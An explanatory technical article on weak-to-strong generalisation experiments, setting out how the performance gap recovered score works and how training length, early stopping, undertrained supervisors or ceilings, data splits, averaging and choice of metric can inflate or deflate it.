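# How training choices change measured gains in weak-to-strong generalisation

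## The weak-to-strong experiment and its score

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a large language model, trained only on the error-ridden answers of a smaller one, becomes more accurate than the smaller one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the standard experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). Nobody can yet study directly how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so the experiment uses the small model in place of the people.

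Researchers express the improvement as a single score, which they use to compare training methods. But the score also depends on ordinary training settings, such as how long and how fast the large model trains. A higher score may therefore come from a better method, different settings, or both.

### Three models and one test

In one example, the task is to judge whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. The researchers know the truth for every question-answer pair. They keep some pairs back as a test set, split the rest in half, and proceed as follows.

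1. They train a small model on the first half, using the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. They run the supervisor on the second half, without showing it the true labels. Its predictions are the weak labels. A soft label is a probability ("70% likely to be correct"), and a hard label is a plain verdict ("correct").
3. They train a larger model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
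4. They train another copy of the larger model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, the reference for what the student could reach.
5. They score all three models on the test set against the true labels.

The data is split in half so that the supervisor does not label the examples it was trained on. Its labels for those examples would be unusually accurate, because it was trained on the correct answers, and the student would then receive nearly correct labels. Burns and colleagues also kept related examples, such as several answers to the same question, in the same half.

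All of these models are first pretrained, which means they are trained on a very large body of general data. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. A batch is a small group of examples that the training program processes together. After each batch, the program makes one update step, in which it measures the loss, a number for how far the predictions are from the labels, and adjusts the model's weights to reduce it. The learning rate controls the size of that adjustment. An epoch is one full pass through the training examples. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the case of 1,000 examples in batches of 50, which make an epoch of 20 steps. A validation set is a group of examples kept out of training that researchers use to check progress and decide when to stop. A random seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order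 of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds usually produce slightly different models.

### Performance gap recovered

The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 76% and the ceiling 82%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 12 points and the student has covered 6 of them, so PGR is 6/12, or 0.5 (also written as 50%).

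A PGR of 0 means that the student is exactly as accurate as its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it is as accurate as the ceiling model, which was trained on true labels. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1. In the same example, a student at 67% would score −0.25 because it is less accurate than its supervisor. A negative score may mean that the method doesn't work, but it can have other causes. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the case of an idea that scores below zero because its training run became unstable, though better settings might still produce a strong result.

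A student at 85% would score 1.25. This is more surprising, because the ceiling model was trained on the true labels and the student was not. The most likely explanations are chance or a ceiling run that fell short of what the large model can do. The ceiling can fall short because it is the result of a single training run with its own settings.

An image-classification experiment by Burns and colleagues illustrates the ratio. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy, as the supervisor and trained two different students on its labels.

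| Student | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | Points gained over supervisor | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 | 0.42 |

The second student is more accurate and gained more points, but its PGR is lower because its ceiling is much higher. It is still the better choice for anyone who wants the best classifier. PGR measures only the share of the available improvement that the weak labels brought out, so it depends on both reference models as well as on the student.

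The formula also leaves out how well the large model performed before fine-tuning. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Such a student can still outperform its supervisor, and so have a positive PGR, even though the training made it worse.

PGR can be computed from metrics other than accuracy. The research group EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, which measures how well a classifier separates the two classes without fixing a cut-off. *What Makes a Strong Model? (2026)* uses prediction error in linear regression. Lower error is better, so the numerator and denominator of PGR both change sign and the ratio is interpreted the same way. But the same student can have different PGRs for accuracy and AUC, so anyone comparing papers should first check which metric each one used.

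### The first results

Burns and colleagues ran the experiment on three kinds of task, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They first trained the student on the unmodified weak labels with no special method, which they call naive fine-tuning.

The first was a collection of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, all converted into yes-or-no questions. Even when a very weak supervisor taught a far larger student, the student recovered more than 20% of the gap, and for the largest students PGR was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and of the student.

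On chess puzzles, where the model must find the best first move, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks.

The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such models to train assistants, so this task is the closest of the three to the supervision problem that motivated the work. It also had the worst results, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

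Burns and colleagues then tried to improve on the naive baseline. Their best-known method, an extra loss term called the confidence loss, raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. No method they tried worked on all three kinds of task.

The basic effect has also appeared with other models. EleutherAI used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student with 8 billion (Llama 3), and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets with a measurable gap. It excluded four more datasets because every model was nearly perfect on them, which left the PGR's denominator close to zero.

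The score is still in use, and much more effort now goes into raising it. Two researchers on the Wen and colleagues team spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem reached 0.97 in five days. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's account of the work, reports that the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but brought no statistically significant improvement when researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with production training systems. A PGR near 1 on one dataset and one pair of models evidently does not guarantee much about the result on others.

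### Why a perfect copy scores zero

Training pushes the student towards the weak labels. If the student learned to give the supervisor's answer to every test question, the two would have the same accuracy and PGR would be 0. EleutherAI concludes that the gain depends on the student not becoming too good at predicting the weak labels.

Suppose the test in the earlier example, where the supervisor scores 70%, has 100 questions. The student gains a point on its supervisor for each question that it gets right and the supervisor gets wrong, and loses a point for each that it gets wrong and the supervisor gets right. To reach 76%, it must disagree with the supervisor on at least 6 questions. To reach the ceiling of 82%, it must disagree on at least 12, so a student that agrees with its supervisor on more than 88 questions cannot have a PGR of 1, whatever the training method. Disagreement can also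 lower the score. A student that disagreed only on 12 questions that the supervisor got right would score 58%, with a PGR of −1.

The usual explanation for why the disagreements tend to be improvements is that the large model already has much of the relevant knowledge from pretraining, and the weak labels mainly indicate which task to apply it to. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, go further and identify pretraining as a prerequisite for the effect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers an explanation based on complementary knowledge. If two models know different things, a student that starts at 60% can learn from a teacher at 70% and finish at 75%.

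On this account, the student learns the task sooner, or at least more easily, than it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes. Burns and colleagues ran two experiments that varied how easy the mistakes were to copy, and the results support this account.

In the first, they added a sentence to every prompt that gave the supervisor's verdict on that example, so the large model could fit the supervisor's labels just by reading the prompt. Although the large model had lost none of its knowledge, average PGR under naive fine-tuning fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

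The second experiment held the accuracy of the labels constant and varied the kind of error. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers on features extracted from a language model. In one version, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, and it barely improved on the supervisor. In the other, the researchers flipped true labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's. Random flips have no pattern to learn, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. Labels with the same accuracy can therefore lead to very different scores.

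Ordinary students lie between these extremes. Burns and colleagues found that, under naive fine-tuning, agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. This can only happen if the student repeats some of the supervisor's errors. For example, if the supervisor is right on 70 questions out of 100 and the student agrees with it on 85, the student must repeat at least 15 of its mistakes. This also happens on test questions the student never saw in training, so the student has learned a pattern of error and not just memorised individual wrong labels.

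Theoretical work suggests the same. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2024)* relates the student's gain to its misfit, which is the distance between its predictions and the supervisor's. The paper adds that in classification, the kind of disagreement may matter as well as the amount.

Any training choice that affects how closely the student fits its labels can change PGR, even if nobody intended it as a method. More epochs or a higher learning rate can bring the student closer to the labels, and stopping early can leave it further away. The number of labels also matters. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization (2026)* analyses a linear student that cannot reproduce its teacher exactly, even after training to convergence, because a finite set of labels does not fully determine the teacher. A looser fit is not always better, since a student that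 stops after a few steps has hardly learned the task.

The original results already mix tasks with recipes. Burns and colleagues trained their students differently in each of the three settings:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, on weak labels | No | No |
| Type of weak label | Soft | Hard | Soft |
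| Naive PGR | Often above 50% for the largest students | Near 0 to above 40% | About 10% |

There are sensible reasons to train differently on different tasks. But the 50% result on language tasks and the 10% result on reward modelling differ in both task and training recipe, so the headline figures don't show how much each contributes to the difference. Burns and colleagues list the cause of that difference among their open questions.

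## How training the supervisor and the ceiling changes the score

Most work on weak-to-strong generalisation concentrates on how to train the student. But PGR also depends on the accuracy of the supervisor and the ceiling, which have their own training recipes. If either is trained badly, PGR can rise without any improvement in the student.

### How far one point moves the score

Let $W$, $S$ and $C$ be the accuracies of the weak supervisor, the student and the ceiling, so that PGR is $(S-W)/(C-W)$. The derivative with respect to each accuracy gives the effect of a small change in that model while the other two stay the same:

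$$\frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial S} = \frac{1}{C-W} \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial C} = -\frac{\text{PGR}}{C-W} \qquad \frac{\partial\,\text{PGR}}{\partial W} = -\frac{1-\text{PGR}}{C-W}$$

All three effects have the gap $C-W$ in the denominator, so a small gap magnifies every error. When PGR is between 0 and 1, $C$ and $W$ both have negative effects, so a worse ceiling or a worse supervisor raises PGR.

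In the running example, the supervisor scores 70%, the student 76% and the ceiling 82%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 12 points, so one extra point for the student adds 1/12, or about 0.08, to PGR. One extra point for the supervisor or the ceiling lowers PGR by about 0.04. If the gap were only 3 points, one extra point for the student would add 0.33.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) show this magnification in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their method trains the student on its own answers to questions that a classifier predicts it can answer correctly, and on weak labels for the rest. They tested it on SciQ, a set of science questions, with one large model (Qwen-14B) and two supervisors. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases.

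| Supervisor | Supervisor accuracy | Student, ordinary fine-tuning | Student, new method | PGR, ordinary | PGR, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 83.3% | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 0.45 | 0.71 |

The method added 5.4 points of accuracy with the GPT-2 supervisor and 2.5 points with Qwen-1.8B. But PGR rose more with Qwen-1.8B (0.26) than with GPT-2 (0.19), because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was a third of the size with Qwen-1.8B.

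Small test sets make the problem worse. In the OpenAI repository where Burns and colleagues released their code, the original script uses 200 test examples by default and its replacement uses up to 10,000. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 2.8 points with 200 examples and 0.4 points with 10,000. An error of 2.8 points in the student's accuracy alone would change PGR by 0.24 when the gap is 12 points and by 0.94 when it is 3. The real error is usually somewhat smaller, because all three models answer the same questions and their sampling errors partly cancel out.

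### Undertrained ceilings

Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, "everything the strong model knows". In practice it is measured by a fine-tuning run, which can stop too early or use a poor learning rate. Suppose the ceiling in the running example reaches only 79%, when a better run would have reached 82%. With the student still at 76%, PGR rises from 0.50 to 6/9, or 0.67. The derivative would predict a rise of only 0.125, because it is accurate only for small changes and doesn't account for the gap between supervisor and ceiling shrinking as the ceiling falls. With a ceiling at 75%, the same student would score 1.2.

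On one dataset with one pair of models, methods rank in the same order by PGR as by accuracy, because the formula divides every method's gain by the same gap. Problems arise when researchers compare scores across datasets, model pairs or papers, or when they say how close a method has come to full recovery.

The image-classification experiment from the first section is a real example, because the OpenAI repository includes a second set of results for it. The supervisor, AlexNet, is already trained and scores 56.6% in both sets.

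| Large model | Results | Student accuracy | Ceiling accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet50 | Paper | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.58 |
| DINO ResNet50 | Repository | 61.9% | 64.5% | 0.67 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | Paper | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.42 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | Repository | 66.6% | 74.0% | 0.57 |

For ViT-B/8, most of the increase comes from a better student. The lower ceiling alone would have raised PGR only from 0.42 to 0.44. For ResNet50, the ceiling also improved, which lowered the score. Measured against the paper's ceiling, the repository's student would have scored 0.75.

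When a method would also improve the ceiling, researchers have to choose whether to apply it there too. On reward modelling, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of unsupervised training on the task's text before it saw any labels, and they gave the ceiling the same training when they reported the result. Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, and such a step lifts the student from 76% to 78% and the ceiling from 82% to 84%. PGR is then 8/14, or 0.57. Against the old ceiling it would be 8/12, or 0.67. The matched ceiling is the better reference for measuring how much accuracy the student loses by training on weak labels, since the two models then differ only in their labels.

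### Undertrained supervisors

Undertraining the supervisor has two effects. It lowers $W$, which raises PGR if the student stays the same. But the student won't usually stay the same, because the supervisor also writes the labels, and worse labels tend to produce a worse student. The result depends on how much of the damage reaches the student:

| Scenario | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
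|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 70% | 76% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Supervisor loses 3 points, student loses none | 67% | 76% | 82% | 0.60 |
| Supervisor loses 3 points, student loses 1 | 67% | 75% | 82% | 0.53 |
| Supervisor loses 3 points, student loses 1.5 | 67% | 74.5% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Supervisor loses 3 points, student loses 3 | 67% | 73% | 82% | 0.40 |

PGR stays constant when the student loses $1-\text{PGR}$ points for each point the supervisor loses. If the student loses less than that, PGR goes up even though both models get worse.

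Lang and colleagues' results suggest that real students can gain at very close to this break-even rate. On SciQ, the student under ordinary fine-tuning gained 0.53 points for each point by which Qwen-1.8B was more accurate than GPT-2 as a supervisor. The break-even rate was 0.54, so PGR hardly changed. PGR also hardly changed on CosmosQA, a set of reading-comprehension questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the student gained 1.07 points for each point, and PGR rose from 0.04 to 0.18. But these comparisons replaced one supervisor with a different model. No published experiment appears to vary only how long the supervisor trains, so the direction of the effect of undertraining itself can only be calculated.

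Theory supports both effects. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the student's error is at most the supervisor's error plus a term that grows with the disagreement between the two models. A worse supervisor therefore raises this upper limit, although a particular student's error may fall below it.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) studies when a student outperforms its teacher in simplified models with regularisation, a penalty that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. Stopping training early often has a similar effect. The student could outperform a teacher that had too much regularisation. When the teacher had the best possible amount, the student outperformed it only if the student's pretrained features suited the task well enough. By analogy, part of a measured gain may come from correcting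 errors caused by poor supervisor training, and that part would disappear if the supervisor were trained properly.

A weak supervisor stands in for fallible people, so its weakness is intended. But when researchers compare small and large supervisors, all of them need to be equally well trained. Otherwise the effect of size can't be separated from that of undertraining. The supervisor learns from true labels, so researchers can check its training fairly easily by holding some of those labels back for validation.

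Some papers don't train the supervisor on the task. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) uses the performance of small, ready-made chat models as $W$. Burns and colleagues first trained their supervisors on the task with true labels, so the two sets of PGR scores have different starting points and are not comparable.

### Which data and settings the ceiling gets

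The OpenAI repository contains two versions of the language experiment, which train the ceiling on different data. Burns and colleagues warn that the code is not well tested and does not use exactly the paper's settings, so readers can't use it to establish how they produced the published figures. But other researchers, including Lang and colleagues, build on it.

The older script, `train_weak_to_strong.py`, follows the standard procedure, so the student and the ceiling both learn from the second half of the data and differ only in their labels. The newer script, `train_simple.py`, uses the first half to train every model that receives true labels, so the ceiling learns from the same examples as the supervisor, while the student learns from the second half.

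The newer arrangement saves computing time because one training run can supply both a ceiling and a supervisor. GPT-2 Medium, for example, can be the ceiling when GPT-2 is the supervisor, and the supervisor when GPT-2 Large is the student. The halves are random and equally large, so on average the ceiling should be about as accurate as before. In a single experiment, however, the difference between student and ceiling now also depends on which examples fell in each half. If training on the first half rather than the second happened to raise the ceiling's accuracy by one point, PGR in the running example would fall from 0.50 to 0.46.

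Sharing runs also links the errors in different results. A poor GPT-2 Medium run raises PGR in the pair where that model is the ceiling and may also raise it in the pair where it is the supervisor, so high scores from both pairs are not independent evidence.

Another benefit of the random split is that the supervisor labels the same kind of data it learned from. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) examines what happens when the supervisor's training data differ from the student's. On 11 of 19 types of corruption in ImageNet-C, a collection of artificially degraded photographs, the student did worse than its supervisor. With data like these, it would matter much more which half the ceiling was trained on, because a ceiling trained on the supervisor's half would have learned from a different kind of image than the student.

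The repository's `sweep.py` passes the same options to every run, so a researcher who doubles the student's epochs also doubles them for the supervisor and the ceiling. A change in PGR then reflects changes in $W$, $S$ and $C$ together. The older script has a separate setting for the student's epochs, but if the researcher leaves it blank, the student trains for the same number of epochs as the other two models. To isolate the effect of the student's recipe, researchers need to reuse one set of weak labels and one ceiling for every student.

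### Which pairs count and how to average them

Both plotting notebooks in the repository leave out pairs of models of the same size and pairs in which the ceiling does not beat the supervisor. PGR makes little sense for the second kind of pair. With a supervisor at 80% and a ceiling at 79%, a student at 81% would score −1 and a student at 78% would score 2.

The rule has a drawback, because it selects pairs by their results. When two models are nearly equal, the ceiling may score just above or just below the supervisor by chance. The rule keeps the pairs in which it scores just above, and their denominators are tiny. If the ceiling is 0.2 points better than the supervisor, a student one point above the supervisor scores 5 and a student one point below scores −5. The rule also removes cases in which a larger model gains nothing from true labels. The remaining figure describes only pairs with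 a gap to recover, and readers need the number of excluded pairs to interpret it.

The notebooks then take the median PGR for each training loss, and Burns and colleagues report medians across their language tasks. A median limits the influence of scores like 5 and −5, but it can hide serious failures. For example, five tasks with PGRs of −2.0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 would have a median of 0.4 and a mean of −0.08. Graphs can also hide failures, and EleutherAI notes that one of its plots cuts off some extremely low scores.

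The order of the calculation also matters. Suppose researchers run the same pair with two random seeds:

| | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 70% | 76% | 82% | 0.50 |
| Seed 2 | 72% | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| Average accuracy | 71% | 75.5% | 78.5% | 0.60 |

The older notebook calculates PGR separately for each run and then takes the median, which gives 0.75 here. The newer one first averages the supervisor's and the ceiling's accuracy across seeds, then compares each student with those averages. This gives the two students PGRs of 0.67 and 0.53, with a median of 0.60. Averaging first is usually steadier, because a run with an unusually small gap between supervisor and ceiling has less influence.

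The newer notebook groups the supervisor and ceiling runs by model size alone, so if the results folder contains runs of one, two and five epochs, it averages all of them. A student trained for one epoch would then get a score based partly on five-epoch ceilings. Runs with different recipes therefore need separate folders.

### Accuracy, ROC AUC and nearly solved datasets

Accuracy on a yes-or-no task depends on a cut-off, usually a probability of 50%. ROC AUC, which has no cut-off, is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

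PGR can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated from accuracy or AUC. Suppose a student gives every correct answer a probability of 45% and every wrong answer 20%. Its AUC is 1 because it separates them perfectly, but it labels everything "wrong" because every probability is below 50%. Its accuracy on a balanced test set is therefore 50%, the same as guessing. A student that picks up its supervisor's tendency towards low probabilities can thus have a poor PGR on accuracy and a good one on AUC. A method that only corrects the cut-off raises PGR on accuracy and leaves PGR on AUC unchanged. AUC is the better measure of whether the student can tell right from wrong, but accuracy is more relevant if the student will have to give verdicts.

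Neither metric is useful when a dataset is too easy. The four datasets that EleutherAI excluded had AUCs above 0.999 for all three models. If the supervisor scored 0.9991, the student 0.9990 and the ceiling 0.9996, PGR would be −0.2, although the models would perform almost identically. Excluding such datasets is sensible, but any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a dataset just below it can still have a very small gap between supervisor and ceiling. Wen and colleagues addressed this in advance by choosing two models with a substantial performance gap.

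### Raw scores and alternatives to PGR

The simplest safeguard is to publish $W$, $S$ and $C$ next to every PGR, as Lang and colleagues do. Readers can then see the size of the gap and recalculate the score with another ceiling. Wen and colleagues report a rise in PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, which would be an improvement of 8.9 points if the gap were 12 points, and 2.2 points if it were 3. Their choice of models makes a large gap more likely, but readers can't work out its size from PGR alone.

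Some measures do not need a trained ceiling. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measure how much of the distance from the untrained model's score to a perfect score a method closes. An undertrained ceiling can't inflate this figure, but a perfect score may be out of reach for any model, for instance because some test labels are wrong. The researchers combine results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops to zero if the method fails to improve on even one benchmark. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 would have a median of 0.9 but a geometric mean of 0. Their work concerns failures such as deception rather than weak supervision, but the same calculation would work for a weak-to-strong student.

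*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) compares the student's error with that of an optimally trained teacher, which rules out an undertrained teacher as the source of the gain. In the paper's simplified networks, under certain assumptions, the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter.

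*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes the outperforming ratio, which compares the student with a copy of the large model trained on the available true labels. It divides the copy's excess error (error above the unavoidable minimum) by the student's. If the minimum is zero and the copy reaches 80% accuracy, the copy's error is 20%. The student in the running example has an error of 24%, so the ratio is 0.83. Although the student has a PGR of 0.50, training the large model directly on the available true labels would have produced higher accuracy and used fewer resources.

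The newer OpenAI script already trains the model needed for this comparison, because its ceiling is the large model trained on the same true labels as the supervisor. When the script's PGR is below 1, training the large model directly on those labels worked better than weak supervision.

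## Training length and when to stop

When the weak labels and the ceiling are fixed, PGR depends only on the student, and the simplest way to change the student is to train it for longer. In training on true labels, more steps usually help until the model starts to memorise its examples. A student with a weak supervisor can start to get worse much earlier, because it can also learn the mistakes in its labels. The same run can therefore give a high or low PGR, depending on when the researchers stop it.

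### How a student changes during a run

When the student is much larger than its supervisor, a run often goes like this:

1. The student has knowledge from pretraining but hasn't yet connected it to the task. Most weak labels are correct, so the updates push it towards the intended task and its accuracy rises.
2. The student overtakes its supervisor. It now gives the right answer on many examples that have wrong labels, and these examples produce its largest losses.
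3. Further updates reduce those losses. If the supervisor's mistakes follow a pattern, the student learns the pattern, and its true accuracy falls back towards the supervisor's.

As the student becomes more confident in the true answers, wrong labels can come to affect its training more than correct ones. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example pulls on the student's output with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the student gives to the label. Suppose that 70 of 100 hard labels are correct, and that the student gives the true answer a probability of $p$ on every example. The correct labels pull the output towards the truth with a total strength of $70(1-p)$, and the wrong labels pull it away with a total strength of $30p$. The pull towards the truth is stronger at $p=0.5$ (35 to 15), the two are equal at $p=0.7$, and the pull away is stronger at $p=0.9$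 (27 to 7).

This shift alone doesn't make any answer wrong. If the student can't distinguish the mislabelled examples from the rest, it settles at a probability of 70% for the true answer and still gets every question right. Accuracy suffers when the mislabelled examples share a feature. For instance, if the supervisor usually mislabels long questions, the student can lower its loss by reversing its answers to long questions, and it will then do the same on new ones.

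A student can learn its weak supervisor's mistakes without memorising individual labels. Memorising the label of one example usually takes several passes through the data and has little to do with other examples. But a pattern of mistakes recurs throughout the data, so a student can learn it in the first half of an epoch and apply it in the second half. Training only on fresh examples therefore doesn't prevent the student from learning these mistakes. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its weak labels should copy its supervisor perfectly.

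How quickly performance declines depends on which labels are wrong. In one set of experiments, Burns and colleagues kept label accuracy constant and changed which labels were wrong. With a real weak model's mistakes, the strong model often generalised at first and then overfitted. It overfitted much faster when the wrong labels were on the longest prompts, while its generalisation often improved throughout the run when they were placed at random. A stopping point that works for one supervisor may therefore be too late for another.

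### Why weak labels are a poor guide to the best checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Researchers can train for a fixed length and score the last checkpoint, or they can choose an earlier one. Weak-label early stopping selects the checkpoint that best matches the supervisor on validation examples, while ground-truth early stopping selects the one with the highest true accuracy.

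For yes-or-no questions, a short derivation shows what weak-label stopping can't detect. Let $W$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $S$ the student's accuracy and $A$ the agreement between them. Let $a$ be the share of questions that both models get right and $b$ the share on which the student corrects the supervisor. Then $S = a + b$. The models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $A = a + (1 - W - b)$. Combining the two gives

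$$S = A - (1 - W) + 2b$$

We can measure the student's agreement with the weak labels, $A$, from those labels alone, but not how often it corrects them, $b$. If $A$ rises by 7 points while $b$ falls by 5 points, the student's accuracy falls by 3 points, even though it scores better against the weak labels.

The following invented run uses the earlier example, with a supervisor at 70% and a ceiling at 82%:

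| Checkpoint | Supervisor's 70 right answers kept | Supervisor's 30 mistakes corrected | Agreement | True accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 62 | 12 | 80% | 74% | 0.33 |
| Middle | 66 | 13 | 83% | 79% | 0.75 |
| Late | 68 | 8 | 90% | 76% | 0.50 |
| Final | 66 | 8 | 88% | 74% | 0.33 |

Weak-label stopping chooses the late checkpoint, where the student agrees most with the supervisor on new questions. The late checkpoint is better than the final one, where agreement has fallen because the student has begun to memorise individual labels. But it is worse than the middle checkpoint, because agreement keeps rising after that point as the student copies more of the supervisor's mistakes. Weak-label stopping can therefore detect ordinary memorisation, but it tends to select a student that has learned the supervisor's errors.

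### How much better stopping would add

Burns and colleagues tracked true accuracy during training on reward modelling. When the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor, accuracy typically rose steadily to the end. When it was much larger, accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of a single epoch. They found the same kind of overfitting on language tasks, and measured how much PGR would improve if they could stop each run at its best point:

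| Task and training loss | Ground-truth stopping compared with | Difference in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, naive | Final checkpoint | About 5 points |
| Language tasks, naive | Final checkpoint | 15 points |
| Language tasks, naive | Weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language tasks, naive, large gaps only | Weak-label stopping | 15 points |
| Language tasks, confidence loss, large gaps only | Weak-label stopping | About 5 points |

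A point is one percentage point of PGR, so 15 points could mean a rise from 0.40 to 0.55. By subtraction, weak-label stopping gained about 5 points over the final checkpoint on language tasks, though this is approximate because the figures are medians over many model pairs.

Ground-truth stopping uses labels that the experiment is supposed to do without, so it isn't a valid method. Burns and colleagues call it cheating and use it to show what is possible. They warn that the best accuracies may be slightly too high because the evaluations are noisy, which is a general problem when selecting on test data.

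The last two rows of the table matter for comparisons between methods. The confidence loss reduces overfitting to weak labels by mixing them with the student's own predictions. At the largest gap on language tasks, its advantage over naive fine-tuning was roughly 55 points of median PGR. If every run stopped at its best point, the naive student would gain about 15 points and the confidence-loss student about 5, so the advantage would shrink to roughly 45. This estimate is rough because the figures come from overlapping but different groups of models. It suggests that failing to stop at the best point accounts for a modest part of the confidence loss's advantage on these tasks.

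On reward modelling, ground-truth stopping added to the benefit of extra unsupervised training on the task's text. When Burns and colleagues combined the two, PGR reached about 30–40%, compared with roughly 10% for the naive student.

Training length can also distort trends across model sizes. If every student trains for the same length, overfitting lowers PGR most where the gap between student and supervisor is large. PGR could then fall as students grow, even if the larger students did better at their best checkpoints. This may partly explain why PGR fell with student size in the chess experiments, which ran for five epochs without early stopping. But Burns and colleagues show overfitting curves only for reward modelling and language tasks, so the size of the effect on chess is unknown. Larger chess students also agreed less with their supervisors, so copying is less likely to explain the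 whole decline.

### Later experiments with longer training

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* includes one of the few language-model experiments that deliberately vary the number of epochs, in this case to make students imitate their supervisors more closely. With more epochs, accuracy fell for three Pythia students (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters), and GPT-2-XL's accuracy fell below the 90.95% scored by its supervisor, GPT-2-Base.

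Both accuracy and calibration error fell in the Pythia students. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time is well calibrated, despite its many mistakes. A researcher who used calibration to choose the number of epochs could therefore have picked a less accurate student.

Yao and colleagues observed the whole rise and fall in a simulation. Their student learns a direction in a high-dimensional space, and pretraining determines how close to the true direction it starts. Over 2,000 training steps, the error of a student with a good start (a correlation of at least 0.7 with the true direction) quickly dropped below the supervisor's, levelled off and then slowly drifted back towards it. A student with a poor start (a correlation of 0.1) never beat the supervisor, so no stopping point would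 have helped.

Their theorem covers only part of this curve. It gives an upper limit on the student's error after $T$ steps, of roughly the form

$$r^T D_0 + (1-r^T)\,D_\infty$$

where $r$ is slightly below 1, $D_0$ is the limit at the start and $D_\infty$ is a lower final level that depends on the supervisor's bias and the learning rate. As $T$ grows, the limit moves steadily from $D_0$ down to $D_\infty$ and never turns up again. The initial improvement and the levelling off fit the theorem, while the later decline is an observation from the simulation.

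Yao and colleagues trained each student in their language-model experiments for one epoch to reduce overfitting, and did not test other lengths. One epoch is a reasonable precaution, but the reward-modelling curves show that it can already be too long when the gap between supervisor and student is large.

The original comparisons by Burns and colleagues appear to be the only published language-model experiments that test several stopping rules on the same students while holding everything else constant.

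### Recipes and results in the original experiments

In two side experiments, Burns and colleagues trained linear probes, which are new final layers on a model whose other weights stay frozen. They used different recipes for these than for their three main tasks. The number of updates below is calculated from the epochs and batch size.

| Experiment | Epochs | Batch size | Updates per 10,000 examples | Early stopping |
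|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | 2 | 32 | Up to 625 | On weak labels |
| Chess puzzles | 5 | 32 | 1,563 | None |
| Reward modelling | 1 | 220 | 45 | None |
| Language tasks, linear probes | 200 | 128 | Up to 15,625 | On weak labels |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 student | 20 | 128 | 1,563 | None |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/8 student | 5 | 128 | 391 | None |

For the same number of examples, a chess student receives about 34 times as many updates as a reward-modelling student. The updates differ in size, since they also depend on the learning rate and the loss. Still, the differences in PGR could come partly from the number of updates, as well as from the task, the number of passes through the data and the stopping rule.

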